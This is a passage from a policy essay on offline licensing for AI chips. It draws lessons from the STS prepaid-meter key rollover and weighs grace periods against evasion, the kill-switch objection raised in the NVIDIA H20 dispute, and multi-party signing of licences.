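The changeover seems to have gone worse in Nigeria. On the day of the deadline, THISDAY's *Uncertainty as NERC’s Deadline for Meter Update Expires Today* (2024) found that many people had never heard of the upgrade and others had done it but still couldn't load tokens. Investors King (2024) reported the regulator's warning that about three million customers could face estimated bills or disconnection. One customer quoted in Prime Business Africa's *Consumers’ Dilemma As NERC, DisCos Clash Over Metre Upgrade, Replacement Hitches*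 had been without power for 48 hours after several failed attempts. These reports show that honest customers lost power but don't give the number affected, and nobody seems to have published a worldwide count.

Most lockouts were reversible. The STS Association arranged for utilities to keep producing reset codes for a limited time after the deadline, and Legit.ng's *DisCo Shares Good News for Nigerians Yet To Upgrade Prepaid Meters* describes one Nigerian distributor doing so. An issuer of AI licences would need a similar way to restore chips that miss an update.

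The standard treats the rollover as a problem to remedy. Daily Maverick's *Security by design and planned evolution* (2026) defends it as "a deliberate safeguard" that renews old keys, and the new keys did have security value. An AI chip can avoid the rollover with a 64-bit count of minutes, which would last 35 trillion years. If an issuer wants to renew keys periodically, it can give each chip a different deadline, so that a mistake stops a few chips first, not all of them at once.

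### What each remedy gives an evader

Offline licensing can also stop honest owners from using chips that work properly. A chip in Petrie's 2024 design loses the rest of its licence when it loses power, so in a power cut at a site with 100,000 chips, each chip would lose an average of 2.9 days of allowance. If the issuer allows five licences a month, that is a tenth of the site's monthly supply.

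A broken connection to the issuer does harm more slowly. If the chips are at random points in their 5.8-day licences and have no others stored, about 17 per cent will stop within a day, but a job that needs every chip would stop almost at once. Petrie suggests letting each chip store several licences in advance. The 2025 paper adds longer licence terms and emergency delivery by satellite or on a storage device carried to the site.

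The worst case would be losing every copy of the issuer's signing keys, because nobody could then renew a licence. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. The paper also recommends a different key for each batch of chips, to limit the damage from a theft. Separate keys would also limit the damage from losing one.

Most of these remedies also help anyone trying to evade the licence. The table uses the earlier figures for 100,000 chips, which perform about 3.5×10^24 useful operations a day.

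| Remedy | What an honest owner gains | What an owner who has been cut off gains |
|---|---|---|
| One spare licence per chip | 5.8 more days without the issuer | 2×10^25 operations |
| 30-day licences instead of 5.8-day ones | Up to 24 more days | Up to 8×10^25 operations |
| One-tenth speed instead of a halt | Slow service for as long as the fault lasts | 1.3×10^26 operations a year |
| One-tenth speed for a week, then a halt | A week of slow service | 2.4×10^24 operations |
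| An extra copy of the issuer's key | Protection if another copy is lost | Another place to steal the key |

The chip can't distinguish a licence delayed by a broken cable from one the issuer refused to sign. Any grace period that keeps the chip running for an owner with a broken cable therefore also lets an owner who was refused a licence keep using it for just as long.

Letting the chip run slowly for a limited time looks like the best compromise. O'Gara and colleagues mention reduced capacity as an alternative to shutting down, but without a time limit, even a tenth of full speed is enough for a 10^26-operation run within a year. A week at that speed falls well short of the EU's 10^25 threshold and would keep essential services going while the owner contacted the issuer. The chip would have to count the week in protected memory, or the owner could reset the count by restarting the chip.

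### The kill-switch objection

To a buyer who distrusts the issuer, a licence that needs renewal is a kill switch, because the issuer can disable the chip by not signing a renewal, without sending it any signal.

China raised this concern about a chip that wasn't known to have such a mechanism. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the US think tank CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could reveal their location or be open to remote shutdown. NVIDIA strongly denied that the H20 had a backdoor. The summons came weeks after the US government reversed a restriction on selling the chip to China.

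Days later NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them. He compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project to equip telephones with encryption that officials could unlock. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research on hardware controls, cite the same example and accept that it gives the public good reason to be sceptical.

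The parking-brake comparison only partly fits an offline licence. The chip can't receive a shutdown command, so neither the issuer nor a hacker can halt it in the middle of a licence, and the owner knows in advance how much use is left. But an attacker who blocked renewals or destroyed the signing keys could still stop the chips, and 5.8 days' notice would do little to reassure a foreign government.

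CSIS thinks controls built into chips could push buyers towards suppliers in other countries. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the US F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry that the US could control it through its software. This evidence is suggestive at best, because rising costs also played a part. CSIS is criticising the proposed Chip Security Act, which would at first require only location checks. A licence that can stop the chip would presumably meet stronger resistance.

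The H20 dispute had some commercial effect. In August 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Reuters reported that NVIDIA had asked suppliers to suspend work on it. It is hard to say how much the security claims mattered, because China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. In December NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software for data centres, which Reuters reported could show what country a chip was in. Customers install the software themselves, and part of it is open source. NVIDIA also repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches. The company was evidently willing to offer monitoring that the owner controls, but accepting a licence that the owner can't refuse would be a much bigger step.

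O'Gara and colleagues propose a range of safeguards against abuse, such as monitoring only the highest-risk hardware and setting legal limits on what officials may do. Two others bear more directly on kill switches. One is to publish the mechanism's design, which could show buyers that a licence check doesn't send out their data. Buyers would still have to confirm that the chips they receive match the design, perhaps by taking some apart. Publishing the design also wouldn't stop an issuer from refusing a licence for a bad reason.

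The other is to share control among several parties. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips reject any update to the mechanism unless several countries have agreed to it, and raise the possibility of issuing licences jointly. Requiring every party's signature on a licence makes the kill switch worse, because any one signer can shut down the chips by refusing to sign. If any single signature is enough, no country can cut off a buyer alone, but each can license whomever it likes.

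Requiring two of three signatures avoids both problems. If the signers were the United States, China and a third country that both trusted, neither rival could stop the other's chips or license its own without the third country's consent. That could work for an international agreement, but it is much less useful for export controls, because the United States could no longer refuse a licence on its own.
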